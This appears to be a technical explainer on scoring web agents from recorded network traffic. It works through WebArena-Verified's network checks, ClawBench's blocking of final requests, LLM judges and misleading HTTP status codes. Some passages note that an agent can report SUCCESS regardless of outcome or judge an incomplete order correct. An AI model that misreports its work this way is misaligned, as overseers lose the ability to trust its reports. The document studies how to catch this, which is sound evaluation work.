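If the trace contains no submission request, the verdict is failure. A server cannot store an appointment it never received, so the missing request is strong evidence, provided that the recording covers every tab and continues for long enough after the click, and that the verifier can recognise a submission request. The verdict is the same whatever the reason the browser sent nothing, which the trace doesn't show. The agent may have missed the button, or a script may have cancelled the submission.

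A short calculation shows how much depends on the recording. Let `s` be the share of all runs that succeed, `m` the share of successful runs whose submission request is missing from the recording, and `f` the share of failed runs with no recorded submission request. Then the probability that a run succeeded, given that the trace contains no such request, is

`s·m / (s·m + (1 − s)·f)`

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and half of the failed runs have no recorded submission request. If the recorder misses 1 in 200 real submissions, a run without a recorded request has about a 1.5% chance of having succeeded. If it misses 1 in 10, the chance rises to about 23%, and treating every run without a recorded request as a failure would produce many false negatives. These figures are illustrative, but a developer can measure the miss rate by making submissions known to work and counting how many the recorder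 captures.

### Why prefer the response to the page?

The argument for network evidence has three premises:

1. The server decides whether the appointment exists.
2. The server's response follows from that decision.
3. The page changes afterwards, through code that may ignore the response.

If all three hold and the response conflicts with the page about what the server did, a verifier should rely on the response. It still has to compare the appointment with the task to determine whether the appointment was the one the user wanted.

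The first premise is close to true by definition, because for the user an appointment is an entry in the clinic's system. The premise needs some care when the website passes bookings to another organisation or a receptionist, who then decides whether to accept them. In that case, a well-designed web server would reply with a 202 or a status such as "awaiting approval".

The third premise holds for background requests but applies much less to classic forms, where the server supplies the whole page. For these forms, the trace still adds the payload, status code and redirects, but the response is unlikely to conflict with the page.

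There is a more formal way to see why the page adds little. Let `D` be the server's decision, `R` all the responses in the trace, and `P` the page. If everything that the page displays about the decision reached the browser through those responses, then

`Pr(D | R, P) = Pr(D | R)`

A verifier that has fully understood the responses learns nothing more about the decision by looking at the page. The page can help, however, if the recorder misses some traffic or the verifier doesn't understand a response. For example, if the reply is `{"result": 3}`, the verifier may not know what 3 stands for, but the site's own script turns it into "You are on the waiting list" because the developer who wrote the script knew what the number meant.

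The second premise, that sites use status codes as the standard defines them, is the weakest. A developer can program a server to send a 200 whatever happens, and some sites do break the standard's conventions. Developers also have less reason to get the code right than the page. Patients would soon complain about a false confirmation on the page, but they never see the status code, so a wrong one can go unnoticed unless the site's own script relies on it.

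Even an accurate response can become out of date. According to the HTTP standard, a successful response to a PUT request implies only that the server did what the user wanted at the time it processed the request. If the clinic cancelled the appointment a minute later, the trace would still show the 201 status code.

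## Scoring an agent from recorded traffic

To score runs from server responses, a developer needs a recording of the traffic and rules that turn it into a verdict. WebArena-Verified, an audited release of WebArena by the software company ServiceNow, provides such rules, and its documentation is detailed enough for a reader to trace a verdict step by step.

### Recording the traffic

A developer can record traffic in the browser, in the software that controls the browser, or in a proxy between the browser and the site.

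Chrome has a debugging protocol that lets another program inspect and control the browser. The reference to this protocol published by React Native, a framework for building apps, includes a command that returns a request's payload. Response bodies can be lost when the browser moves to a page that runs in a different process, because the setting that keeps them available is experimental and off by default. If the clinic's script receives a JSON reply and immediately opens a confirmation page, a recorder that waits until the end of the run may no longer be able to fetch the reply. The recorder should therefore fetch each body as it arrives.

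If the agent already uses an automation library, it is usually simplest to record traffic through that library. Playwright, for example, can notify a program of every request and response, or wait for a particular response after a click. Its sample code starts waiting before the click, since the program could otherwise miss a fast response.

A proxy relays all traffic between the site and every browser tab, and Playwright can send a browser's traffic through one. On encrypted sites, the proxy can read the messages only if the browser trusts its certificate. Proxies and automation libraries can also block a request before it reaches the site, which is useful on live websites.

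All three methods can produce a HAR file. According to ServiceNow's quick-start guide, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the log of a run consists of only the HAR file and a short report that the agent writes at the end.

### The checks that ServiceNow replaced

WebArena's tasks take place on websites modelled on real ones, including a shop, its admin pages, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a test suite that follows WebArena's scoring protocol, describes WebArena's original checks. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the changes in the first release, lists the replacement for each one.

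| Original check | What it compares with the reference | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `string_match` | The agent's answer, by exact match, by searching for the reference inside it, or with a language model | AgentResponseEvaluator |
| `url_match` | The address displayed at the end of the run | NetworkEventEvaluator and AgentResponseEvaluator |
| `program_html` | Chosen elements of a page after the run | NetworkEventEvaluator |

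Most form submissions belong in the last row. For a booking, the original check might open the patient's list of appointments and look for one on 14 May, while the new check looks for the request that made the booking.

### How the network check reaches a verdict

ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*, the reference page for the network check, and its guide to trace-based scoring together describe this procedure:

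1. Convert the recording into a list of events, each with an address, a method, a status code and the page that the request came from.
2. Sort the events. A page load that uses GET is a navigation, and one that uses POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE is a change.
3. Find the events whose address matches the task's. The match can be exact, by prefix (the address begins with the given text) or by pattern (a regular expression). The task can list parameters to ignore, such as a session number or timestamp, and can require certain request headers.
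4. Take the last matching event, or accept any matching event if the task allows it.
5. Compare its method, status code and headers with the expected ones, along with any parameters and payload that the task specifies.

If no event matches, the check fails. The documentation is not entirely consistent about step 2. It identifies page loads by two headers that browsers attach, but one of its examples labels a request as a navigation even though another header marks it as a background request. The code probably sorts events by a broader rule than the guide describes.

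A task's author can omit most settings. By default, the evaluator requires an exact address, the GET method and a status code of 200, and it examines only the last matching event. These defaults suit a task such as ServiceNow's example, "Open my todos page", but not a form that the browser sends with POST and the server answers with a redirect.

### A booking scored step by step

ServiceNow's worked examples cover navigation and retrieval, and the settings for individual state-changing tasks are in the published dataset. The following task is therefore an illustration that uses the documented settings, not one from the benchmark. The agent has to book 14 May at 10:00 for Ana Ruiz on a site that uses Post/Redirect/Get:

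```
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "url_match_mode": "exact",
  "last_event_only": true,
  "expected": {
    "url": "__CLINIC__/appointments",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "response_status": 303,
    "event_type": "modification",
    "post_data": {
      "patient": "Ana Ruiz",
      "date": "2027-05-14",
      "time": "10:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The text `__CLINIC__` stands for the site's base address, so the task works wherever the tester hosts the site. The agent's run produces this trace:

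```
GET  /appointments/new                   200
GET  /api/free-times?date=2027-05-14     200
POST /appointments                       303  Location: /appointments/4821
     patient=Ana+Ruiz&date=2027-05-14&time=10%3A00
GET  /appointments/4821                  200
```

Only the POST request has exactly the expected address, so it is the last match. Its method, status code and payload agree with the task, so the check passes. The check would fail if the payload contained 14 June.

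Small changes to the settings produce wrong verdicts. If the author specifies POST but forgets the status code, the evaluator defaults to 200 and fails every successful run, because the actual response is a 303. If the author chooses a prefix match, the confirmation page at `/appointments/4821` also matches. The request for that page comes last and uses GET, so the check fails.

Even with the correct settings, a run can fail because the agent checks its work. Suppose the agent books an appointment and then opens the patient's list of appointments to confirm it. On many sites, the booking request and the request for the list have the same address, here `/appointments`, and differ only in method. If the code follows the order in the documentation, it searches by address and headers first and compares the method afterwards. The last match is then the GET request for the list, which has the wrong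 method, so the run fails. The author can prevent this by requiring the form page as the referer, the header that identifies where a request came from.

Another solution is to accept any matching event. This also helps an agent that clicks twice and gets a 303 followed by a 409. But it would pass an agent that saves the right phone number in a patient's record and later overwrites it with a wrong one. A check on the last event would catch that mistake.

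The settings above can also pass a failed run, because a server may answer a rejected form with a 303 too. The author could add a second network check for a request to a page whose address matches `/appointments/` followed by a number, again with the form as its referer. The browser doesn't make that request after a rejection, so the run fails.

No setting lets the evaluator check the body of the reply, although the HAR file can contain it. If the clinic answers a background request with a 200 and `"status": "waiting list"`, the check cannot distinguish that from a confirmed appointment. The expected payload must also be a flat list of names and text values, which fits a classic form better than nested JSON.

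### Why the agent's report must pass too

At the end of each run, the agent has to submit a structured report. For the clinic it would be:

```
{"task_type": "MUTATE", "status": "SUCCESS",
 "retrieved_data": null, "error_details": null}
```

The task type is RETRIEVE, NAVIGATE or MUTATE (changing something on the site). The status is SUCCESS or an error code such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`. According to ServiceNow's *AgentResponseEvaluator*, the check compares the type, the status and any retrieved data with the expected values.

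Every task has exactly one check of this kind, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, and state-changing tasks typically have one or more network checks as well. If `A` is 1 when the report passes and `N1` to `Nk` are 1 when the network checks pass, the score is

`score = A × N1 × … × Nk`

A single failed check reduces the whole score to 0, as does a crash in the scoring software, for example when the agent's report is not valid JSON. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* gives crashes the status "error" instead of "failure", so a developer can review them separately.

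The agent's report prevents some accidental passes. An agent may run out of steps while the right page is open, or it may open the page with the answer but never give the answer. ServiceNow points out that WebArena's original check could pass an agent in the second case because it tested only whether the agent had reached the page.

The agent's report adds little evidence of what the server did with a submitted form, because an agent can write `SUCCESS` every time. The network checks have to provide that evidence. But the report can still make a completed booking score 0, for example when the server stores the appointment but the page doesn't change, so the agent reports `UNKNOWN_ERROR`. As a measure of whether the form went through, that score is a false negative. It is still defensible, because a user who is told that the booking failed may book somewhere else. The result file lists each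 check separately, so a developer can choose between these two standards.

### What the audit changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks in which faulty checks were repaired and ambiguous instructions clarified. Task 10, for example, originally required the "full address" of US international airports near Niagara Falls, and agents returned addresses in different formats. The new version requires the name, state and zip code in separate fields.

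The audit also changed how the software compares answers. The original version searched for matching text, so it could pass a wrong answer such as "14 May is fully booked" when the expected answer was "14 May". The new comparison accounts for data type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, but the value has to match exactly. ServiceNow also removed the language-model judge, so scoring the same files with the same code gives the same result.

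False negatives fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues evaluated. This fits the earlier evidence that rule-based checks under-report success, but it is weak evidence that network traces help, because the audit changed the instructions, the way answers were compared and the source of evidence all at once. Accepting "Jan" for "January", for example, would reduce false negatives without any trace. The figure also doesn't show whether false positives rose or fell.

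The release includes a smaller set of difficult tasks called WebArena Verified Hard. The paper's abstract reports 137 tasks and an 83% reduction in evaluation cost, which matches the share of the 812 tasks left out. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* and the description of the released package, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), both give 258, so the set available today should contain 258 tasks. The 137 probably refers to an earlier selection. With 258 tasks, the saving would be about 68% if every task cost the same, and scores on the two selections would not be comparable.

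ServiceNow chose the 258 tasks using a statistical model of difficulty fitted to runs from eight agents. It then limited the number from each category to keep the set varied. The hardest categories required the agent to change something in several steps, such as by filling in forms, so the quality of the network checks matters most there.

### Whether the checks verify the stored state

According to its documentation, WebArena Verified uses the network trace, not the site's database, to check what the paper's abstract calls "backend state" in tasks that change something. ServiceNow's guide to the first release says that network traces "now cover backend checks". ServiceNow's *TaskEvalContext* lists everything the evaluators receive: the task, the agent's report, the network trace and the configuration. The list includes no database connection, and scoring works even when the sites are not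 running.

The released version therefore infers the change from the browser's request and the server's status code. Of the five questions about a submission, it covers what the browser sent and part of what the server returned, but it does not establish what the site stored.

The original check could catch some errors that the network check misses. If a fault in the clinic's program saved the appointment for 15 May although the payload said 14 May, a check that opens the list of appointments after the run would find the wrong date, but the network check would pass the run. However, the original check had to find the date on the page, so a change in the page's layout could make it fail a correct booking.

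### Re-scoring old runs and surviving redesigns

The clearest advantage of working from recordings is that developers can score runs offline. If a developer discovers that the clinic task expects a 200 where the site sends a 303, they can correct the task and re-score every stored run without starting the agent or the site. Each result file includes checksums, which are short codes calculated from the scoring software and from the task data. If a run's score changes, the developer can compare checksums to see whether the software or the task data also changed.

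Offline scoring also avoids having to keep the websites running. *Web$hell* had to leave out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data they need could not be downloaded. The agent still has to run in a live browser once, and a new rule can use only what the recorder saved. If the recorder left out response bodies, no later version of the software can check them.

ServiceNow also claims that network checks keep working after a site is redesigned, which is convincing for changes in appearance. The clinic can move its "Book" button or rename the list of appointments without affecting the submission request. But if the clinic replaces its classic form with a script that sends JSON to `/api/appointments`, the old check marks every booking as failed, even though the page may look identical. Network checks depend on addresses and field names much as the original checks depended on page layout. Neither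 dependence causes much trouble on a fixed test site, but a live website can change its addresses, field names or layout without notice.

The limits listed in the documentation mostly concern what the page displayed, including content that loaded later, and they matter little for checking whether a booking went through. A more serious problem for form submissions is that an agent can sometimes reach the right result by a route the task's author did not expect.

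*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that its agent, Baya, can create a post on WebArena's discussion forum without sending the browser request that WebArena-Verified checks for, so the network check fails even when the post is created. For such tasks, the researchers kept ServiceNow's corrected instructions but used WebArena's original outcome checks. A browser-only agent could have the same problem if the clinic offered two booking forms that submit to different addresses. A pattern can match both addresses, but a single expected payload cannot match both forms if their field names also differ. Adding a second network check would not help, because every check has to pass.

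## Capturing the final request on live websites

ServiceNow can let agents submit any form in WebArena-Verified because the tester hosts the websites. On a real clinic's website, every successful booking would take an appointment away from a patient. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents use live websites but avoids this problem by blocking only the final request. The agent does everything a user would, including clicking the final button, but the test software saves the resulting request instead of letting it reach the server. The 153 tasks cover 144 sites and include purchases, bookings and job applications.

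### How annotators choose the request

Participants listed websites they use regularly and proposed tasks for them. Annotators turned the proposals into written instructions, and a person then completed each task in the same recording setup that the agents would use. During this reference run, the annotator identified the request that would make the final change and noted its address pattern, method and any required payload fields.

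NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), the documentation from the group that maintains the software, gives the pattern for a task on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs:

```
{
  "url_pattern": "taskrabbit\\.(com|ca)/(api/v\\d+/jobs|book/\\d+/confirm)",
  "method": "POST"
}
```

The pattern matches two possible addresses on either the US or the Canadian site. It doesn't check the payload, so a match shows only that the browser tried to send a request to one of these addresses.

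The method works only if a single request makes the whole irreversible change. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded tasks with several such requests in a row, and tasks with required identity checks or real payments that they could not safely block. For example, booking at a clinic that charges a deposit as soon as the agent picks a time, before the agent clicks "Book", would not qualify.

### From the click to the verdict

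The software uses Chrome's debugging protocol to hold each outgoing request and compare it with the task's pattern. Requests that don't match continue to the server. When a request matches, the software saves the payload and blocks the request. According to NAIL Group, it then stops the agent and ends the recording.

A match is not yet a pass. In the original study, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each run afterwards. It received the instruction, the reference run, the blocked payload if there was one, and five records of the agent's run: a video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. The score is

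`score = J(q, T_a, T_h)`

where `q` is the instruction, `T_a` the agent's run, `T_h` the human reference run, and `J` the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. The agent can take a different route from the human as long as it reaches an equivalent end.

To test the judge, people reviewed all 153 runs from each of two agents. They agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The published rates imply that the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they cannot have passed any of the same runs. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have done better, agreeing with people 91.5% of the time. The judge did far better on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, where the same arithmetic shows that it passed 51, people passed 53, and both passed 47 of the same runs.

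### What a blocked request can show

A blocked request shows exactly what the browser tried to send, so a verifier can still compare the payload with the task. This evidence doesn't depend on what the page displays, which will usually be an error or nothing at all if the last request never arrived. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the judge should not fail a run just because the block prevented a success page.

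But a blocked request never reaches the server, so there is no response to examine. The payload would look the same even if the clinic would have refused the booking. Of the five questions about a submission, a blocked request shows what the browser sent and helps us judge whether that was what the user wanted. It cannot show how the server would have responded or what it would have stored.

The software also blocked the annotators' final requests when they recorded the human reference, so no server accepted those payloads. If an annotator made an error that only the server would detect, the reference would contain it, and the judge would compare every agent with that faulty reference.

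Blocking can also make a score too harsh. An agent whose first matching request contains a mistake cannot correct the form and resubmit it, though some of these runs would have succeeded that way on the real site. Other scores are too generous because some runs with a convincing payload would have failed there. Nobody can estimate whether scores are too high or too low overall without sending some of the requests.

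### What the other write requests were

Zhang and colleagues checked the blocking in all 153 human reference runs. The software caught every annotated final request that the person reached and did not wrongly block any recorded navigation traffic. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when the browser sends the expected request.

They also examined the traffic from the agents' runs. Eight models each attempted all 153 tasks, for a total of 1,224 runs. Besides the final requests, these runs produced 177,687 requests that used POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE, the methods normally used to make changes. The table gives the published shares and the averages per run calculated from them.

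| Type of request | Share | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% | 83 |
| Bot challenges, and reads sent as POST | 41.5% | 60 |
| Login | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Shopping cart and session state | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Form validation | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Addresses or contents with words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% | 0.4 |

The total averages about 145 requests per run, but the runs varied widely. The median GPT-5.4 run made no outgoing requests, so runs in which the agent actively used the site must have made more than the average.

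The reads in the second row mostly come from GraphQL, a query language that lets a page send both reads and changes as POST requests. When an agent looks up free appointment times on a clinic site that uses GraphQL, the browser may use the same method, and even the same URL, as when the agent books an appointment.

These figures show why "some POST returned a 2xx code" is worthless as a test of success. The paper gives no status codes for the background requests, but tracking services routinely accept what browsers send them. Even if only 1 in 20 of these requests got a 2xx response, independently of the others, a run with 145 of them would have a 99.9% chance of at least one 2xx response. The test would pass almost every run in which the agent opened a few pages.

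Bayes' rule expresses the same point:

`odds(success | 2xx) = odds(success) × Pr(2xx | success) / Pr(2xx | failure)`

Here "2xx" means that at least one write request in the run received a 2xx status code. Both probabilities on the right are close to 1, so the odds barely change. The judge passed about 18% of the 1,224 runs. A verifier that accepted any 2xx would also have rewarded most of the roughly 1,000 runs the judge did not pass, except those in which the browser sent nothing.

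A verifier needs the specific address and contents of the request, so somebody has to annotate each task. Counting only requests to the clinic's own domain would remove most of the tracking but leave many reads and logins. Looking for words such as "checkout" would leave the 464 requests in the last row of the table, and Zhang and colleagues found none that committed an irreversible action. These requests were previews of insurance quotes, requests that set up payment forms, and draft checkouts on Shopify, a platform that many online shops use.

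### Soko Glam: a match on an empty form

Even an annotated pattern can match the wrong request. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the Korean skincare collection on Soko Glam, a beauty shop, and complete the checkout. It found the collection, added a cleansing balm for $21 and a serum for $25, and opened the checkout page. It then entered the email address and name and began typing the street address, but the recording ends mid-word at "664 Spadin".

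The agent never clicked the button that the human had clicked to submit the form, but a request still matched the task's pattern. The page had automatically sent this request, one of Shopify's draft checkouts, with the street address, city and phone number empty. A verifier that checked only for a match would have counted the run as a success. The judge failed it because the agent had not reached the final step.

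The draft checkout probably triggered the block and cut the agent off while it was still typing, since the software stops the agent when a request matches. Zhang and colleagues instead present the case as an agent that does everything right but never commits to the purchase. But the run lasted 173 seconds, so neither the 30-minute limit nor the five-minute inactivity limit could have ended it, and an agent halfway through a word is unlikely to have quit voluntarily. If the block ended the run, the test caused the failure, and the run is weak evidence of whether the agent would have placed the order.

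A pattern that required a non-empty street address would have prevented the early match. The draft would have passed through to Shopify, and the agent could have continued.

### DoorDash: an order the agent considered correct

In another task, the same model had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets with the fastest delivery on DoorDash, a food delivery service. It found a McDonald's and switched to the lunch and dinner menu. It added the Big Mac, then a 20-piece box of McNuggets, for which it had to choose three sauces. It concluded that "Both items are correct" and continued to the checkout page.

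The agent did not finish selecting the fastest delivery. A request called `dropoffOptions` matched the task's address, but its payload lacked `cartId`, the field that identifies the shopping cart. The check reported that this field was required, and the judge failed the run. A verifier that relied on the agent's own assessment would probably have passed the run.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's confidence didn't match the actual state of the server, but the missing field shows only that the payload lacked something the annotator expected. The wording of the error matches a common Python library for checking JSON, so it probably came from ClawBench's own check, not from DoorDash, and it doesn't show how DoorDash would have responded. The name `dropoffOptions` also suggests that the request may have concerned delivery preferences instead of the order itself.

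The paper is also inconsistent about what the user wanted. In the case study, the task is to order one 20-piece box, but a table of failures elsewhere lists the agent's error as not choosing two 10-piece boxes. Under the first version, the agent had the right food in the cart. A verifier that compares payloads with instructions needs one fixed version of each instruction, and an annotator who edits the instruction has to update the reference too.

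### Why there are more passes than blocked requests

The software blocked a matching request in 111 of the 1,224 runs. The success rates range from 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they imply 215 passes. Even if every run with a blocked request passed, the judge must have passed at least 104 runs without one, nearly half of the 215 passes.

Of the 153 tasks, 85 were passed by at least one model, but the 111 blocked requests came from only 35 tasks. So in at least 50 tasks, every pass came without a captured final request.

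Under the judging rules, an agent can pass if it completes every step before a phone verification that it cannot get past. If the form requires a phone number and the agent recognises this, it doesn't have to click the submit button, provided that everything before it was correct. On a clinic site that confirms new patients by text message, an agent could therefore pass without the browser sending the booking.

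Tasks that require payment add to the difference. The agent must try to pay with a fake credit card, although the payment will fail. According to NAIL Group, these tasks have a placeholder pattern that no request can match. Their example is an order for one Pad Thai on Uber Eats, with the note "no peanuts". The judge decides this task from the recording alone, checking that the agent reached the final checkout step, the cart holds exactly one Pad Thai, and the address and note are right.

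In the same example, NAIL Group write that the software captures the request when the agent taps "Place Order", but it cannot do so because the pattern matches nothing. The request would continue to Uber Eats, and the invalid card would have to prevent the order.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many passes came from each rule. The rules are reasonable for measuring how far agents get on sites they cannot fully use, but the published success rates do not measure how often agents sent a correct final request. For about half of the passes, the judge had to rely on the screen, the agent's actions and other traffic.

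### Reaching the right address with the wrong payload

NAIL Group changed the rule in May 2026. A second set of tasks, called V2, has 130 tasks on 63 platforms, and the score now has two stages. The first checks whether the final request matches the task's pattern. In the second, a language model compares the blocked payload with the instruction. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, the current leaderboard, combines them as

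`reward = intercepted AND match`

Under this rule, an agent can no longer pass a task by stopping before phone verification. The rule requires a real pattern for every task, because no agent could pass a task with a placeholder pattern.

In one early V2 entry, the agent reached the right address in 63 tasks (a first-stage score of 48.46%), but the judge confirmed the payload in only 24 of them (18.46% on both stages). TIGER-Lab's page lists these scores under a model called Owl Alpha, while NAIL Group attributes them to GLM-5.1 and gives Owl Alpha much lower scores. NAIL Group is probably right, because its later results again give GLM-5.1 a first-stage score of 48.5%.

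The later results, published with version 0.6.0 of the software in June 2026, use two versions of the second stage. Under the lenient one, a payload passes if nothing in it contradicts the instruction. Under the strict one, an ambiguous payload fails. These are the four highest-scoring models:

| Model | Right address | Right address and payload, lenient | Right address and payload, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
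| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

A verifier that checked only the address would overstate success by at least about ten percentage points under the lenient rule and would at least double the strict score. The gap between the two rules is larger than the gap between neighbouring models. GLM-5.1's 18.46% from May is close to its strict score, so the jump to 34.6% probably reflects a more lenient judge rather than a better agent.

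Payloads are often ambiguous because sites send codes instead of words. The clinic's form might send this:

`{"patient_id": 553, "slot_id": 90217}`

This payload neither contradicts nor confirms a booking for Ana Ruiz on 14 May at 10:00, so the lenient rule would pass it and the strict rule would fail it. To decide, the judge would need the earlier response in which the clinic's server listed slot 90217 with its date and time. NAIL Group describe the recorded traffic as requests with their headers, bodies and parameters, and don't mention responses. A recorder that also saved responses could clarify many ambiguous payloads while still blocking the final request.

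The judge also adds some uncertainty. It runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also one of the agents in the table. Owl Alpha's score on both stages fell from 4.6% in May to 0% in June under both rules, although its first-stage score stayed at 14.6%. Leniency should not lower a score, so something else must have changed, perhaps because a judging run failed. However, NAIL Group reports that two independent runs of the same model gave first-stage and lenient scores within two percentage points of each other.

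The ranking also depends on the measure. TIGER-Lab sorts models by the first stage and uses the full reward only to break ties, which would put GLM-5.1 ahead of GPT-5.5. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard*, an older copy, sorts by the full reward, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead under either version of the payload check. Sorting by the full reward is better for judging whether agents submit what users asked for.

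These scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the browser, which was Hermes for all four models in the table. With OpenClaw, the program from the original study, GLM-5.1 did not reach the right address in any of the 130 V2 tasks. On the original 153 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% with OpenClaw and 56.9% with Hermes.

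## When network signals mislead

On a test site, unlike in ClawBench, the submission request reaches the server and a verifier can read the reply. The reply is useful evidence of what the server did, but it can be misleading, and the recorder sometimes misses the exchange.

If a server rejects a form with a success code, the verifier misinterprets the response. If the clinic later cancels an appointment, the trace no longer matches what the site has stored. If the agent picks the wrong month, the booking isn't what the user asked for, even if every server response is accurate. If the browser sends the booking through a channel that the recorder doesn't cover, the trace omits it. Missing traffic mostly causes false negatives, while the other three failures mostly cause false positives.

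### Rejected forms with a 200 status code

Many server programs reject a classic form by returning the same form with error messages in it. The reply often has a 200 status code because the server did succeed in producing a page:

```
POST /appointments
     patient=Ana+Ruiz&date=2027-05-14&time=10%3A00
200  (the booking form again, with "Enter a phone number" beside a field)
```

The address, method and listed values all match the task, so a verifier that checks only these and the status code will pass a failed run.

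If the clinic answers accepted bookings with a 303, the verifier can require a 303. If the site uses 200 for both outcomes, the verifier has to read the body. A booking form in the reply is a better warning sign than any particular error text, because the wording differs between sites and languages. Requiring positive evidence, such as a new appointment number, is safer than passing every reply where the verifier finds no error. The trace contains all this information if the recorder saves response bodies, though ServiceNow's network check doesn't read them.

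### GraphQL errors inside a successful reply

On sites that use GraphQL, a 200 response with an error in the body can be correct behaviour. The GraphQL Foundation's developer guide, *Serving over HTTP*, recommends a single address for all requests, usually `/graphql`. Requests that change data, called mutations, must use POST. The reply is JSON, with results under `data` and any problems under `errors`. If `data` is not null, the server should send a 2xx code even when there are errors, because HTTP has no code for partial success.

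A refused booking might therefore look like this:

```
POST /graphql
     mutation { bookAppointment(patientId: 553,
                                start: "2027-05-14T10:00") { id } }
200  {"data": {"bookAppointment": null},
      "errors": [{"message": "This time is no longer available"}]}
```

Here `data` contains an object, so it isn't null, although the only result inside it is.

The guide follows a draft specification called GraphQL over HTTP, which developers are free to ignore and which is still changing. ChilliCream's *HTTP Transport*, the documentation for a GraphQL server called Hot Chocolate, compares two revisions:

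| Situation | Revision of May 2025 | Revision of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The reply contains both data and errors | 200 | 294 |
| The request fails validation | 400, or 200 if the browser asked for ordinary JSON | 422 |
| The request body is not valid JSON | 400 | 400 |

A verifier could use the new 294 code to detect the refused booking above, but Hot Chocolate still follows the 2025 rules by default. The code is also not officially registered, and the HTTP standard requires software that doesn't recognise it to treat it as a 200, so a verifier that follows this rule would miss the signal.

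Some sites put errors in a third place. On Centra, an e-commerce platform, every mutation's reply includes a list called `userErrors`. According to Centra's *handling errors*, a non-empty list means that the server changed nothing. The clinic's version would be:

```
200  {"data": {"bookAppointment": {
        "appointment": null,
        "userErrors": [{"message": "This time is no longer available"}]}}}
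```

A reply can refuse a submission without including a top-level `errors` field, so a verifier that looks only there will miss the refusal. The software company Archive recommends in its API documentation checking the status code first, then `errors`, then `userErrors`. That order is a good default for a verifier, although a site can use other field names.

Reading the response body also protects a verifier against changes in a site's status codes. In January 2026, commercetools, which makes software for online shops, began returning a 400 for GraphQL queries with invalid input. It had previously returned a 200 with errors in the body. A verifier that relies on status codes could give different verdicts on the same mistake in recordings from December and February.

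The status code of a follow-up query can also mislead. Salesforce's *Status Codes and Error Responses* states that its GraphQL service returns a 200 even for an invalid record ID. If the verifier looks up appointment 4821 on a service like this, it has to check that the reply contains the appointment, because the status will be 200 whether or not the appointment exists.

GraphQL can also cause false negatives. One request can contain several mutations, and Kraken (2026), a software platform for energy companies, gives an example in which the first succeeds and the second fails. In Kraken's old format, the reply was `"data": null` with a list of errors. The schema did not allow the second result to be null, so the failure removed the first result from the reply too. A new format, scheduled for 28 September 2026, keeps the first result. If the clinic's page books the appointment and saves a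 new phone number in one request, and only the phone number fails, a reply in the old format could contain no sign of the appointment even though it exists. On sites with the old behaviour, a verifier should treat a null `data` field as undecided whenever the request contained more than one mutation.

### How often a 200 lacks the expected page

The closest measurement of misleading success codes covers page fetches rather than form submissions. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, a study separate from *ClawBench*, Zhang (2026) fetched 10,307 web addresses over three days, using only GET requests and never logging in. Of these addresses, 7,293 were pages, including popular sites and sources cited in a question-answering dataset. The rest were random paths that should not exist, two on each of 1,507 sites.

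A client that doesn't run scripts received a 200 status code for 60.2% of the pages. Of those replies, 20.9% lacked the page's main content. Some contained an empty frame for scripts to fill, while others contained a bot check, an error message or the site's homepage. Empty frames and partly loaded pages were the largest group on popular sites. They matter less for web agents, which use a real browser. When Zhang loaded the empty frames in a browser, 75% filled with the main content.

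The results for random paths are more relevant to a verifier. Among sites that answered, 13.1% returned a 200 for an address that did not exist. If the clinic's server does this, a 200 for `/appointments/4821` is not evidence that the appointment exists. The verifier can check by also requesting an appointment number that cannot exist and comparing the replies.

The percentages depend heavily on AI labels. A DeepSeek model classified each reply with HTTP status 200 from its address, title and first 3,000 characters of text. A reply also counted as unusable if it contained less than half the content a real browser displayed. Claude, a model from another company, then reviewed 300 replies without seeing DeepSeek's labels. In the part of the data those replies came from, the unusable share was 20.0% by Claude's labels and 25.5% by DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek overcounted by the same proportion everywhere,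 the 20.9% figure would fall to about 16%.

In a small human check, Zhang labeled 60 of the pages Claude had reviewed. Of the 57 that could be decided, Zhang agreed with Claude on 47 about whether the reply was usable. Zhang then discussed the 10 disagreements with Claude, and all 10 ended with Claude's label. According to the abstract, the human check retained every reviewed label "after discussion", but the 82% agreement beforehand is better evidence of accuracy. All the fetches also came from one network location, and sites block visitors partly by location.

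Even a modest error rate can badly distort a later measurement. Zhang also tested whether cited pages still supported the claims that cited them. When every 200 response was treated as the cited page, 21.9% of the citations appeared to have lost their support. Excluding the unusable responses lowered the figure to 5.8%.

The best combination of simple rules flagged a reply if the site had redirected a deeper address to the homepage, if the reply resembled the site's answer to a random path, or if it contained fewer than 930 characters of text. On the reviewed sample, this combination caught 86% of unusable replies and wrongly flagged about 6% of usable ones, slightly above the 5% target. When Zhang left out the random-path comparison, it caught 79%. A trained text classifier caught 91% of unusable replies but wrongly flagged 13% of usable ones.

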